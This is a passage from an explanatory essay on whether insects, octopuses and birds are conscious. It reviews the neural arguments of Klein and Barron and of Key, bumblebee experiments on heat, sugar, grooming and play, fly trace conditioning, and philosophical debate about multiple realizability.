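2. The way home is the reverse, 40 metres west and 30 metres south. The straight line is √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres long, at a compass bearing of about 233 degrees, roughly south-west.
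3. The bee is facing north, at 0 degrees. The shorter way round to 233 degrees is a left turn of 127 degrees.
4. During the flight home, a gust swings the bee round to 253 degrees. The active patch on the ring moves by 20 degrees, but the stored goal does not, and the mismatch makes the bee turn back to the left.

A simple steering rule that would produce these turns is

turn = k × sin(goal − heading)

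where k sets how sharply the bee turns and a negative result means left. At the flower, sin(233° − 0°) is about −0.80, a strong turn to the left. After the gust, sin(233° − 253°) is about −0.34, a gentler one. When the heading matches the goal, the result is zero and the bee flies straight. The bee does not work with degrees or square roots, of course. Its neurons represent directions as patterns of activity, and the difference between two patterns sends a stronger signal to one side of the body than to the other.

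Insects can also steer towards goals other than home. The mushroom bodies, which link sensory cues to reward and punishment, influence whether an insect turns towards something or away from it. Their output also depends on the insect's state, so the smell of food attracts a hungry fly more than a fed one. Behavioural experiments suggest that insects weigh possible rewards and punishments against each other.

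### How well the insect brain matches the midbrain

Klein and Barron compare the vertebrate midbrain with the whole insect brain, not just with the central complex:

| Task | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Track hunger and other needs | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of neurons that release chemicals such as dopamine |
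| Learn what is good or bad | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Choose between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, the large region that connects the others |

Merker once excluded insects because an older account placed their choice of action in the nerve clusters that move the body, not in the brain. Klein and Barron reply that very small disruptions near the central complex can stop an insect from acting on its own initiative. Their evidence comes from Frédéric Libersat and Ram Gal's work on a wasp that stings cockroaches in the brain. A stung cockroach can still walk but rarely starts walking. In *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), Merker accepted that the middle of the insect brain was a plausible candidate for his kind of interface.

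Merker also accepted that the number of neurons need not matter. A bee has fewer than a million, a mouse has 68 million and a human has 86 billion. He compared this to DNA copying, which works the same way for a short strand as for one with millions of units. He estimated that everything a person sees with one eye, in black and white and at full sharpness, amounts to only about 164,000 pixels. Small brains could therefore have the right organisation for consciousness, but with less detailed experiences.

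The two systems match less closely in how they represent space. The colliculus maps where things are around the animal, while the ring of heading cells represents the direction the insect is facing relative to something outside it. To steer home by compass, an insect needs a heading and a goal, but not a map centred on its body. Merker wrote that physiologists still had to test whether the different kinds of information in the insect brain come together in one set of coordinates centred on the animal. On his account, whether an insect is sentient depends on the answer.

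Klein and Barron have since dropped the requirement for a map. In *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), they propose that what matters is a common framework, the "phenomenal interface", in which the brain works out what each possible action is worth. For a foraging bee, the interface lists each action's expected value for nectar, pollen, remaining energy and predator risk, and a later process chooses between the lists. The brain cannot add these values at fixed rates, because pollen may be nearly worthless one day and urgently needed the next. In their theory, the central complex and the mushroom bodies together make up the insect version of the interface. This account fits insect anatomy better than Merker's maps do, but it moves away from the vertebrate model on which the argument was based.

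The evolutionary history is uncertain too. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth have argued that the central complex and the vertebrate basal ganglia descend from a common structure. If so, insects would not be a fully independent example, and the closest vertebrate relative of the central complex would be the basal ganglia rather than the colliculus, which Klein and Barron compare it to.

### The circuits that Key and colleagues require

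Key and colleagues reject the argument from the midbrain and propose a different test. They think an animal experiences a stimulus only if its brain monitors its own processing of that stimulus. Their test concerns how the brain organises this computation, and they say an animal does not need a cortex to pass it.

The monitoring depends on forward models, circuits that learn to predict another circuit's output from its input. Suppose someone picks up a hot cup and the pathway for harmful heat responds with a strength of 8.

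1. The first forward model receives a copy of the incoming signal and predicts a response of 6.
2. A separate circuit, the comparator, subtracts the prediction from the actual response. The error of 2 goes back to the model, which adjusts itself to do better next time.
3. A second forward model predicts what the first one will predict. It also receives information from the rest of the brain, such as the fact that the person has just poured boiling water. Another comparator corrects it in the same way.
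4. The second model's prediction goes out to the rest of the brain.

They argue that a single model would not be enough, because the cerebellum uses forward models to control movement and people do not need a cerebellum to be aware. Even the two-level arrangement is only a minimum requirement, and they do not specify what further step turns its predictions into a conscious experience.

They then looked for this arrangement in fruit flies. In larvae, harmful heat or pressure activates sensory neurons in the skin, and circuits in the nerve cord make the larva bend and roll away. Those circuits contain no separate monitor and no comparator. The brain adjusts the escape but is not necessary for it.

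The mushroom body came closer to what Key and colleagues require, which is a separate circuit that models how the whole pathway turns inputs into outputs. Some dopamine neurons in the mushroom body compare an incoming harmful signal with what it already predicts, and send back the difference as a teaching signal. Key and colleagues count this as ordinary learning, because the comparison takes place inside the processing circuit and no circuit outside it models the pathway. In adult flies, they also considered the fan-shaped body, a part of the central complex that responds to electric shocks. Suppressing some of its neurons makes flies avoid shocks less, and activating them makes flies avoid places without shocks.

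Their abstract concludes that fruit flies cannot feel pain. The body of the paper is more careful. It gives a reason not to accept that insects have experience, and allows that the model or the known anatomy may be incomplete. The evidence supports only this more careful claim. Researchers have since mapped the wiring of the adult fly brain in far greater detail, so they can search more thoroughly for the missing circuits.

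The larger weakness is the requirement itself. Damage to the corresponding human circuits disrupts pain, which is evidence that people need those circuits to feel pain, but not that every possible experience requires them. A simpler brain might produce a simpler feeling by other means. Insects also predict more than the larval escape circuit suggests. A fly predicts how the scene will move when it turns, and some dragonfly neurons respond more strongly at the place a moving target is about to reach. But these predictions are about the world and the insect's own movement, and nobody has shown that insects have a second level of processing that monitors them.

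### Klein and Barron's replies

Five years before the 2021 model, Klein and Barron's response to the commentaries addressed an earlier version of this objection, in which Key required "observer" networks that represent the brain's own sensory processing. They suspect that an observer network is a brain within the brain, which would only move the problem of explaining experience somewhere else. They also point out that if Key means circuits that summarise sensory signals or feed results back to earlier stages, insects have both. The first reply mostly doesn't apply to the 2021 model, because that model describes ordinary circuits doing subtraction. The second doesn't answer it either, because feedback alone does not make a two-level monitor.

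Other critics asked why a bee could not carry out all these functions without feeling anything. Klein and Barron think this worry often rests on a rule from the Victorian psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who advised against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. The rule counts against insect experience only if experience is a "higher" process, and the two sides disagree about whether it is ancient and widespread. This reply is fair to anyone who puts the whole burden of proof on Klein and Barron, but it still leaves them without a positive reason to think that carrying out these functions involves feeling.

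Klein and Barron do not credit the nematode worm *C. elegans* or box jellyfish with experience. The worm has a centralised nervous system, combines several senses and can learn, but it has no sense that tells it where things are. When hungry, it wanders at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to a place where it found food before. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, but nothing in their nervous system brings the information together.

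Robots are a harder case for Klein and Barron. A robot vacuum cleaner tracks its own position, maps a room and returns to its charger when the battery is low. In 2025 they denied that such a machine is conscious, arguing that to be conscious it would have to solve these problems in the same way as a phenomenal interface does. They say only that this involves a transformation nobody has yet identified, and they leave open whether an artificial system could carry it out. Until someone specifies the transformation, the theory cannot explain why the bee is conscious and the vacuum cleaner is not.

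### Which premise is most doubtful

Most of the doubt concerns the second premise, which depends on disputed observations of people who cannot describe what they feel. Researchers can check the other two by tracing connections and recording from neurons. The results so far are mostly favourable, though the question about shared coordinates in insects remains open. Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, who largely support the case for insects, also found that the weak points in that case lie in Merker's ideas.

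Even if a child with hydranencephaly who had no cortex at all turned out to be conscious, this would show only that the remaining human brain can produce experience, not that it does so by modelling a moving body in space. The midbrain and its neighbours also control wakefulness, regulate the heartbeat and breathing, and release chemicals throughout the brain, and any of these functions might contribute. Insects have no midbrain, so the argument extends to them only if the modelling is what produces experience. No experiment on vertebrates has yet separated the modelling from everything else those structures do.

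## Tests of attention and valuation in bees and flies

Behavioural experiments test valuation, selection and integration in insects more directly than Klein and Barron's argument does.

*In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) reported that injured honeybees did not shift their preference towards sugar water containing morphine, although an animal seeking relief might do so. It also suggested testing whether bees weigh harm against other needs and whether they groom an injured part of the body. Lars Chittka's laboratory at Queen Mary University of London has since run versions of both tests on bumblebees.

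### Sugar against heat

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested 41 bumblebees one at a time, letting each choose among four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two were a different colour and held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Each bee first foraged with all four feeders at room temperature. The researchers then heated the pads under the first two feeders to 55 °C and let the bee forage again.

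When all four feeders held 40% sugar, the bees made half of their feeding visits to the first pair before it was heated and 30% once it was hot. They disliked the heat but did not avoid it completely. When the cool feeders held weaker sugar, the bees put up with the heat more often. Stronger sugar in the cool feeders drew bees away from the first pair at both temperatures, but more so when that pair was hot.

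This stronger effect is the evidence for a trade-off, and it is modest. It comes from 32 bees and has a P value of 0.039, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 25. Every bee also did the heated stage second, when it had had more practice with the colours, and that practice could have made its choices depend more strongly on sugar. But practice can't explain why bees with four equally sweet feeders moved away from the hot pair.

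The bees seem to have chosen largely from memory. They can't detect the concentration of unscented sugar water without tasting it, yet the average number of landings without feeding fell from 2.45 on the first foraging trip to 1.09 on the last. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes a follow-up in which ten bees chose in the same pattern even when the feeders were empty, which a reflex triggered by heat on the feet could not produce.

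Researchers treat trade-offs as a marker because of an idea that the physiologist Michel Cabanac developed by studying rats. Cabanac and a colleague found that thirsty rats drank more of a liquid when it was sweeter and when the tunnel leading to it was warmer, and that small changes in sweetness or warmth had small effects. He argued that rats compare such different things on a single scale of how good or bad each feels.

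But an animal can make a trade-off with a very simple neural circuit. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, will cross a harmful barrier to reach the smell of food, and is more likely to do so when the smell is stronger, the barrier weaker or the worm hungrier. Brown and Birch explain that some of these decisions need only three neurons, two to detect the competing chemicals and one to add up their signals. In a commentary on Birch's criteria for sentience, the neurogeneticist Björn Brembs points to another worm "trade-off", between hunger and the risk of drying out, that results from a single inhibitory connection.

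### A robot that makes the same choices

Bees learn which colour to visit, so the worm's circuit would not be enough for them, but a slightly larger program would be. Suppose a small robot with a colour camera, a sugar sensor and a thermometer visits the same four feeders, and pink marks the two feeders with 40% sugar.

1. The robot stores one number for each colour.
2. After each visit, it calculates a score: one point for every 10% of sugar, minus 0.85 points if the pad is hot. A cool 40% feeder scores 4, and a hot one scores 3.15.
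3. It moves the colour's stored number halfway towards the score. If pink stood at 4 before the heating, the first hot visit lowers it to 3.575 and the second to about 3.36. With more visits it approaches 3.15.
4. It picks pink with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is pink's number minus the other colour's. Equal numbers give 50%, and a larger lead for pink gives a higher percentage.

Once the stored numbers have settled, the robot visits the 40% feeders this often:

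| Sugar in the other feeders | 40% feeders cool | 40% feeders hot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 20% | 88% | 76% |
| 30% | 73% | 54% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% |

The heat penalty of 0.85 is set to match the bees' 30%, and the value of sugar is arbitrary, but the robot broadly behaves as the bees did. It accepts heat for better sugar, and the quality of the other feeders matters more when the 40% pair is hot. It would also keep choosing by colour for a while if someone emptied the feeders. Brown and Birch list this kind of mechanism, which they call "unconsciously learned habits", among the ways to make a trade-off without sentience.

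The robot stores how good a colour was but not what it offered. To test whether bees do the same, researchers could teach them that pink means salty water and yellow means weak sugar, keep them somewhere hot until they needed salt, and then let them choose between empty feeders. The robot would still choose yellow, because it would have to taste the salty water again before its stored number for pink could rise. If the bees went straight to pink, they must have remembered the salt and worked out its new value. That would make the single-number explanation much less likely for bees, but it would not prove that they felt anything, since a larger program could store salt, sugar and heat separately.

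Brown and Birch suggest another test, based on the way pain takes over a person's attention. If current pain affects choices more than remembered pain, a bee should need more sugar to stay on a hot pad than to choose it from a distance. The robot applies the same penalty in both cases. They add that people sometimes dread a future pain more than they mind a present one, so the difference might not always be in this direction.

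### Grooming a heated antenna

Entomologists have often argued that insects ignore their injuries and so don't feel pain. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* traces this argument to a 1984 review by C. H. Eisemann. The standard examples include ants that walk on broken legs and mantises that keep mating while their partner eats them. These are mostly anecdotes, and until recently nobody had measured whether insects tend their injured body parts.

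Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, touched one antenna of each of 30 bees with a soldering iron heated to 65 °C. They touched another 28 bees with the cold iron and left 24 untouched. In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot iron groomed the touched antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other one for 0.8 seconds. Bees touched with the cold iron groomed the touched antenna for 1.2 seconds and the other one for 0.6 seconds, which was not a significant difference.

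The effect was short-lived. Over the full 25 minutes, bees in both groups groomed the touched antenna more than the other one, and heat made no detectable difference. The heat was too brief to cause lasting harm, so the experiment does not show how bees treat a wound.

The main rival explanation is a reflex. Frogs with severed spinal cords move a leg roughly towards the place where an experimenter hurts them. Gibbons and colleagues reply that the bees aimed more precisely, and that signals from the antenna go directly to the brain. The second point rules out a reflex confined to the nerve cord, but not one that involves the brain. Stimulating certain neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord is enough to make flies groom their antennae.

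With this result, the researchers count bees and their relatives as meeting five of the eight criteria that Birch's team applied to octopuses, which is enough for "strong" evidence on that scale.

### Optimism, liking and play

A gloomy person is more likely to expect the worst from an unclear situation. Cwyn Solvi and colleagues looked for a similar effect in bumblebees in 2016, in an experiment described in the review *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025). Bees learned that a blue target on the left held sugar water and that a green one on the right did not. When they then encountered a turquoise target in the middle, bees that had just received a tiny, unexpected drop of sugar water flew to that target sooner than the others. The effect depended on dopamine, a chemical that carries reward and punishment signals in many animals.

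The drop may simply have made the bees keener to feed. Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, prefer this explanation because other experiments show that an unexpected reward raises a bee's appetite. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, but this is a weak argument because an animal's drive to feed can rise without the animal feeling anything. A 2024 experiment by Olga Procenko and colleagues, in which physically stressed bees expected less reward, supports their view better. The bees had to choose actively between responses, so a general loss of appetite is a less convincing explanation.

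In July 2026, a team that included Andrew Barron published an experiment in *PNAS* that separates wanting food from liking it. According to Wang's *蜜蜂拥有内心世界* ("Bees have an inner world", 2026), bumblebees repeatedly stuck out their tongues after tasting something sweet, but wiped their tongues and shook their heads after something salty or bitter. These could have been fixed reactions to particular chemicals, so the researchers dehydrated some bees by keeping them at 40 °C. These bees also stuck out their tongues after tasting salty water.

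The team then gave the bees two chemicals that affect eating in mammals. Dopamine made the bees keener to find food but did not increase the tongue movements. Endocannabinoids, which make eating more pleasurable for mammals, did. Birch called this the first time that anyone had separated wanting from liking in bees. Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist at Caltech, agreed that bees evaluate tastes flexibly, but said that the experiment could not establish that they feel pleasure in the human sense.

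If dopamine drives wanting and not liking in bees, as the 2026 result suggests, then the earlier optimism-like response, which depends on dopamine, looks more like a stronger appetite than a better mood. The two experiments measured different behaviour, so this inference is tentative, but it favours the view of Baracchi and his colleagues.

Bees also do things for no obvious reward. In a 2022 study that Chittka and colleagues describe, bumblebees rolled small coloured balls near their nest for extended periods, with no sugar to gain. Young bees did this more than old ones, as with play in many vertebrates. They were probably not searching for food, because bees give up on an empty flower after a few tries, whereas these bees kept returning to the balls and rolled them more over time. Rolling the balls seems to have been rewarding in itself. But bees could have evolved a drive to practise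 handling objects when young, sustained by an internal reward signal that need not be a feeling.

Behaviour that looks emotional may not involve feeling. After repeated inescapable shocks, many animals stop trying to escape even when they can. Psychologists call this learned helplessness and have used it in dogs as a model of depression. Even a headless cockroach can show something similar. Chittka and colleagues accept that the behaviour alone is poor evidence of feeling, but they doubt that antidepressants would reverse it in a headless animal, as they do in some intact insects.

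### How the mushroom bodies assign value

Much of what researchers know about valuation in insects comes from teaching flies to avoid a smell. *Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells* describes the circuit. Kenyon cells, the neurons that make up most of each mushroom body, receive information about smells, and dopamine neurons bring in the signal for punishment. Learning works roughly like this:

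1. A smell activates its own small set of Kenyon cells.
2. An electric shock activates dopamine neurons that reach the same part of the mushroom body.
3. The dopamine changes the connections between the active Kenyon cells and the mushroom body's output neurons.
4. When the smell returns, the changed output makes the fly turn away.

A honeybee's mushroom bodies have about 170,000 internal neurons but only a few hundred output neurons. They receive detailed information about a smell and produce something closer to a judgment of whether it is good or bad. This is a fairly pure form of valuation, but a robot can do the same job with stored numbers.

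### Attention and recognition

Honeybees can direct their attention according to what they have learned. They fail to learn to tell two camouflaged shapes apart even after long training, but they can do it if they first learn the same shapes without camouflage.

Expectation can also mislead bees. In a 2008 experiment, Thomas Ings and Chittka hid robotic crab spiders on some artificial flowers. When a bee landed on one of these flowers, foam-covered pincers held it briefly. The bees later avoided flowers with spiders, but they also inspected and rejected many safe ones. Chittka and colleagues compare this to hallucinating a spider. A simpler explanation is that the attacks made the bees more cautious, so weaker evidence of a spider was enough to deter them.

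Recordings from insect brains show signals that accompany attention. When a fly attends to a new object, activity in its central complex rises and falls 20 to 30 times a second. Human brain activity has a similar rhythm, around 30 times a second, during focused attention. In bees walking in virtual reality, a distinct pattern appears in the visual part of the brain before the bee chooses one of two objects. These signals are good evidence that insects select among objects, but the similar rhythm does not mean that fly and human brains are doing the same thing.

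A better test would use a type of surprise that depends on awareness in people. Suppose someone repeatedly hears three identical tones followed by a different one (CCCA, CCCA, CCCA). The human brain reacts to the change from C to A even when the person is unconscious. If the next group is CCCC, the last tone matches the ones just before it but breaks the larger pattern. The brain's response to this is linked to conscious awareness. By the time of the 2025 review, fly researchers had tested only the simpler kind of surprise, using a light of one colour after a series of another. A fly response to the broken pattern would be more informative than any brain rhythm.

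Chittka and colleagues also list perceptual rivalry in flies, but it is weak evidence for the same reason as in pigeons.

Bumblebees can learn by touch, in the dark, that balls come with sugar and cubes do not, and later pick out a ball by sight. This is some of the best evidence of integration in insects, because the bee must connect what it felt with what it sees. It might not need a full mental image of the ball, since linking the feel and look of a single feature, such as a corner, would be enough to tell a ball from a cube.

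### Learning across a gap

In delay conditioning, the ordinary kind, a cue overlaps with the event it predicts. For example, a tone might still be playing when a puff of air hits the eye. In trace conditioning, the puff comes some time after the tone stops, so the brain has to keep some trace of the tone until then. *Trace conditioning in insects* (Dylla, Galili and colleagues, 2013) explains that in common vertebrate experiments, trace conditioning needs the hippocampus but delay conditioning does not.

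Experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire in the 1990s made trace conditioning a marker of consciousness. In the trace version, their volunteers learned to blink at the tone only if they had noticed that it predicted the puff. Later work weakened the link. *Fishnition* cites evidence that people can learn this way even from cues masked to escape their notice, and that some patients in a vegetative state can too.

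Flies can also learn to link two events separated by a gap in time. Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, glued each fly to a pin inside a small sphere with images projected on it. The fly could beat its wings and try to turn, and a camera tracked the wingbeats. The researchers paired a burst of heat from a laser with an upright T for some flies and an inverted T for the others. After seven rounds of training, they showed each fly both shapes and measured which one it steered towards. Flies learned to avoid the punished shape even when the heat came up to about 20 seconds after the shape had disappeared.

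The researchers then added half-second puffs of air as a distraction, with 40 flies in each group. The puffs disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. To check whether delay conditioning had survived only because it was stronger to begin with, the team also tried longer, stronger and more frequent puffs, and shortened the training, but delay conditioning still survived.

Both kinds of learning needed certain ring-shaped neurons in the central complex. During trace conditioning, these neurons began to stay active for longer after the shape disappeared, and the air puffs shortened this activity again. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in these neurons impaired trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. Grover and colleagues see a resemblance to the global workspace. One of them, Jean-Pierre Changeux, helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory.

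Distraction is an imperfect sign of attention. In *A behavioral defect of temporal association memory in mice*, which tested nine animals per group, a flashing light reduced the time mice spent freezing in response to the tone only from 56% to 48%. An intended distraction can even strengthen the learning, as the title of *Potentiation rather than distraction in a trace fear conditioning procedure* indicates.

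A more recent experiment suggests flies also learn when to expect the punishment. In *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons* (2026), one type of dopamine neuron developed activity during the gap that followed the expected time of the punishment. Together with the ring-neuron recordings, this is good evidence that a fly can hold a cue in memory and use it to predict an event. A timer and a short-term store that new input can overwrite would do the same, so the case for consciousness still depends on the disputed link in humans.

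### Adamo's objection

Shelley Adamo, of Dalhousie University, thinks insects probably do not feel pain, mainly because of how their brains are wired. *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (Adamo, 2019) starts with evidence from patients with electrodes in their brains, who moved a muscle as soon as they felt a painful laser pulse. One network of brain areas responded before the patients felt anything. They felt pain a fraction of a second later, when a wider network combined information about the injury with emotion and memory.

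Adamo argues that insects have something like the first network but apparently not the second. Signals from harmful stimuli reach both the mushroom bodies and the central complex, but the two seem to process them largely in parallel. Both have few output neurons, and Adamo found no direct connections between the mushroom bodies and the central complex's fan-shaped body. Ants seem to show the same division when they navigate, switching between remembered landmarks and a compass based on the sky.

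The trace conditioning results partly support this view. Silencing the mushroom bodies did not significantly affect how well flies learned to associate shapes with heat, although flies need the mushroom bodies to associate smells with shocks. But as with the octopus, separate learning systems do not rule out a shared feeling.

Adamo acknowledged that indirect routes connect the two regions and that further research might reveal more integration. Detailed wiring maps of the fly brain have since shown mushroom-body output neurons that connect directly to the fan-shaped body. The bees' choices also show that information about heat, sugar and colour comes together somewhere. The robot does this with a single sum, so the behaviour does not show that bees have anything like the human network. However, the human network may be far more than a simple pain requires. Adamo allows for this, but doubts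 that even a modest feeling would benefit an insect enough to justify the resources it would need.

She estimates that adding just 100 neurons would increase the energy a fly's brain uses by about 0.1%. Robots can behave adaptively without feelings. In one simulation, robots that normally accepted poor food took only good food when a predator was near. If insects can get the same behaviour from a circuit that uses less energy, evolution should favour that circuit.

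Chittka and colleagues object that the argument from robots would count equally against pain in mice. They add that if insects learn, attend and avoid danger without consciousness, it is hard to explain why humans would need consciousness to do the same things. The first objection holds for behavioural evidence, although mice also have brains much more like ours. The second depends on the assumption that consciousness evolved because it was useful for these tasks. Adamo's argument also depends on an assumption, that feeling requires neurons beyond those that do the valuing. If feeling is just certain kinds of valuing, an insect would need no extra neurons for it.

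## What the animal brains share and whether shared functions explain consciousness

The second step of the argument is to identify the three functions that the animals' brains seem to share. The table lists the structure that probably performs each function and grades the evidence that the brain performs it, not the evidence that the animal is conscious.

| | Integration | Selection | Valuation |
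|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | NCL and other hubs. Good: the wiring fits, but nobody has recorded a broadcast across areas | NCL. Strong: activity builds until one answer wins | Probably the basal ganglia and midbrain, as in other vertebrates. Moderate: few direct tests in birds |
| Octopuses | Probably the frontal and vertical lobes. Good for the behaviour, weaker for the location | No known structure. Weak | Vertical lobe, at least for learning. Moderate: octopuses avoid harm, but nobody has shown a common scale of good and bad |
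| Insects | Central complex and mushroom bodies. Moderate: bees link touch and sight, but perhaps only for single features | Central complex. Good: activity follows the object the insect attends to | Mushroom bodies. Strong: researchers have traced much of the circuit |

The best-understood valuation circuit is in insects, whose consciousness is much less certain than that of birds. Good evidence that an animal's brain performs a function therefore doesn't necessarily indicate that the animal is conscious.

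Some of the low grades may only reflect a lack of research. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (Mallatt and Feinberg, 2021) reported that researchers had found circuits in vertebrates and arthropods that code good and bad, but had not looked for them in cephalopods. The choice of test matters too. According to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, tasks that test memory and attention have given strong evidence of conscious processing in mammals and birds, but mixed or limited evidence in insects. Many of these tasks require long training and have little to do with what the animal does in the wild.

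### Necessary and sufficient

If one animal without a neocortex is conscious, then a neocortex is not necessary for consciousness. But the second step requires that integration, selection and valuation be sufficient, so that anything that performs them is conscious. No number of conscious animals with these functions can establish this, because the animals have so much else in common.

Birds, octopuses and insects all have living cells that use energy to stay alive, a body that can be hurt, and neurons that communicate with electrical pulses. Mallatt and Feinberg's list of features common to vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods also includes many subtypes of neuron, brain waves that synchronise different regions, and a brain of perhaps more than 100,000 neurons. Consciousness might require one or more of these features in addition to the shared functions.

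Every animal in the table has living tissue, so comparing them cannot show whether consciousness needs it. Living tissue could be like oxygen in a fire. Someone who studied fires only in ordinary air would find that fuel and heat determine whether something burns, but might never think of oxygen because it was always present.

The human cerebellum consists of living, electrically active neurons, yet it seems to contribute little to experience. Living neural tissue is therefore not enough to produce experience, and how the neurons are connected or what they do must also matter. This is a good reason to take functions seriously, but it does not show that the same functions would produce experience in some other material.

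The animals hardly differ in material. The philosophers Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel call a property "substrate flexible" to the extent that different physical materials can produce it. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, they count two living things as substantially different in substrate if their basic chemical building blocks differ, for example if their proteins use different amino acids. By that standard, a crow, an octopus and a bee all have the same substrate. They are evidence that consciousness can occur in brains with different layouts, but they provide no evidence about whether it can occur in brains with a different chemistry.

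Pober and Schwitzgebel look for greater variety beyond Earth. They estimate, conservatively in their view, that at least a thousand species in the observable universe have complex goals, communication and cooperation, and that their chemistry varies. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if only the species with our chemistry were conscious. This gives some reason to doubt that Earth's biochemistry is special. But nobody has observed any of these species, and the argument would not show which functions are sufficient for consciousness. It also leaves open whether consciousness requires living matter of some kind, a possibility that *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* takes seriously.

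### Putnam's octopus

Philosophers used the octopus to argue about minds long before anyone tested it for pain. Hilary Putnam made the example famous in a 1967 paper, later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He argued against the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. For that theory to be true, every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc, would have to be in that same state, and no creature that cannot feel pain could ever be in it. Putnam took it as certain that octopuses feel pain.

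He admitted that such a state might exist. Octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also produce the same physical basis for pain every time. But he thought this was an ambitious hypothesis. The theory was also meant to cover every mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals.

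Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described an organism by a table that gives, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each possible next state and each movement. For example, a hungry octopus that sees a crab might have a 90% chance of attacking and a 10% chance of waiting. To feel pain, an organism would need sensors for damage, a ranking of outcomes with damage near the bottom, and an ability to learn from experience. It could be made of any material, as long as it followed the right table.

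He added that no creature able to feel pain can be divided into parts that each have this kind of organisation, so that a swarm of bees would not count as one sufferer. Oddly, this implies that if an octopus's arms and the rest of its body each had the right organisation, the octopus as a whole could not feel pain, even though its parts might.

### The objection about grain

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that Putnam's argument depends on comparing minds more loosely than brains. They point out that human and octopus hunger are the same only in a very general sense, such as that both lead to a search for food. The two animals look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. If we ignore these differences when comparing their hunger, we should ignore similar differences when comparing their brains, and then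 the brains may match too. If we count the differences in both comparisons, neither the hunger nor the brain state is the same. Either way, the case for one mental state with several physical bases becomes much weaker.

Bechtel and Mundale also point out that neuroscientists routinely compare species. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann compared the cortex of 55 species to make his map, and gave the same number to what he took to be the same area in each. Much of what researchers know about human vision comes from macaques. They could not have learned it this way if each species' brain processed visual information in its own way.

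But Brodmann's species were all mammals, and their brains are similar largely because they inherited them from a common ancestor. *Testing Multiple Realizability* objects that only brain traits that evolved separately can test Putnam's claim. This seems right, because a macaque and a human could share a visual system even if an octopus saw by completely different means.

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro raised a related problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains using corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal is irrelevant. Two corkscrews that work in different ways may share so little that the only general truth about them is that they remove corks. Shapiro calls such generalisations "numbingly dull".

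The three functions could face the same criticism. "Conscious brains assign value to outcomes" is a real discovery about how brains work only if valuation in a crow, an octopus and a bee has something in common beyond its effects. Otherwise, it is as uninformative as "mousetraps catch mice". The bee's mushroom bodies and the octopus's vertical lobe do have a similar wiring plan, but nobody has shown that the crow's valuation system shares it.

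In 2016 Shapiro and Thomas Polger set out four conditions for a real case of multiple realizability. As Mallatt and Feinberg paraphrase them:

1. Both animals have the same kind of mental state.
2. Different mechanisms produce it.
3. The differences between the mechanisms are part of how each one produces that state.
4. The differences are more than the ordinary variation found within one kind.

Few of the standard examples passed. In one experiment, researchers redirected the visual pathway of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. The ferrets responded to light as if they saw it, which looks like vision with a new physical basis. But they could not distinguish things as well as normal ferrets can, so Polger and Shapiro concluded that this was not quite the same kind of vision.

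They defend a "modest identity theory", which holds that similar mental states usually have similar brain mechanisms. Polger had argued earlier that very different creatures may share a mental state because they share some physical feature. The second step of the argument has to rule this out, and the animal evidence does not.

### A crow and a monkey at four levels of detail

Suppose a crow and a monkey each see a faint light and report it a few seconds later. Whether their brains do this in the same way depends on how much detail we include in the comparison.

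- At the level of whole regions, they differ. The monkey's prefrontal cortex has layers and lies at the front of the brain. The crow's NCL is unlayered and lies at the back.
- At the level of basic cell roles, they match. Both forebrains have input neurons, neurons that connect different parts of the forebrain, and output neurons.
- At the level of detailed connections, they differ again. In the bird's sensory areas, the connecting neurons send more feedback to the input neurons, and the input neurons also send signals straight to the striatum.
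- At the level of molecules, they probably match closely. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecular signals to turn short-term memories into lasting ones, so crows and monkeys very likely do too.

Looking more closely does not steadily make the brains more different. The answer changes at each level.

Mental abilities can also be described at different levels of detail. The crow and the monkey share an ability if we describe it as "reporting a faint light after a delay", but not if we include their speed and the sharpness of their vision. Bechtel and Mundale advise comparing brains and mental abilities at the same level of detail, but we have no way to tell which level of brain description corresponds to which level of mental description.

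We can choose between levels by asking which one explains the ability. Mallatt and Feinberg point out that lampreys have the same three cell roles but lack the higher mental abilities of birds and mammals. Those roles are therefore too basic to explain what the crow and monkey can do. The detailed connections are a better candidate, and they differ between the two brains. This method is harder to apply to consciousness, because we would first have to know whether the lamprey is conscious.

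### Several routes under tight constraints

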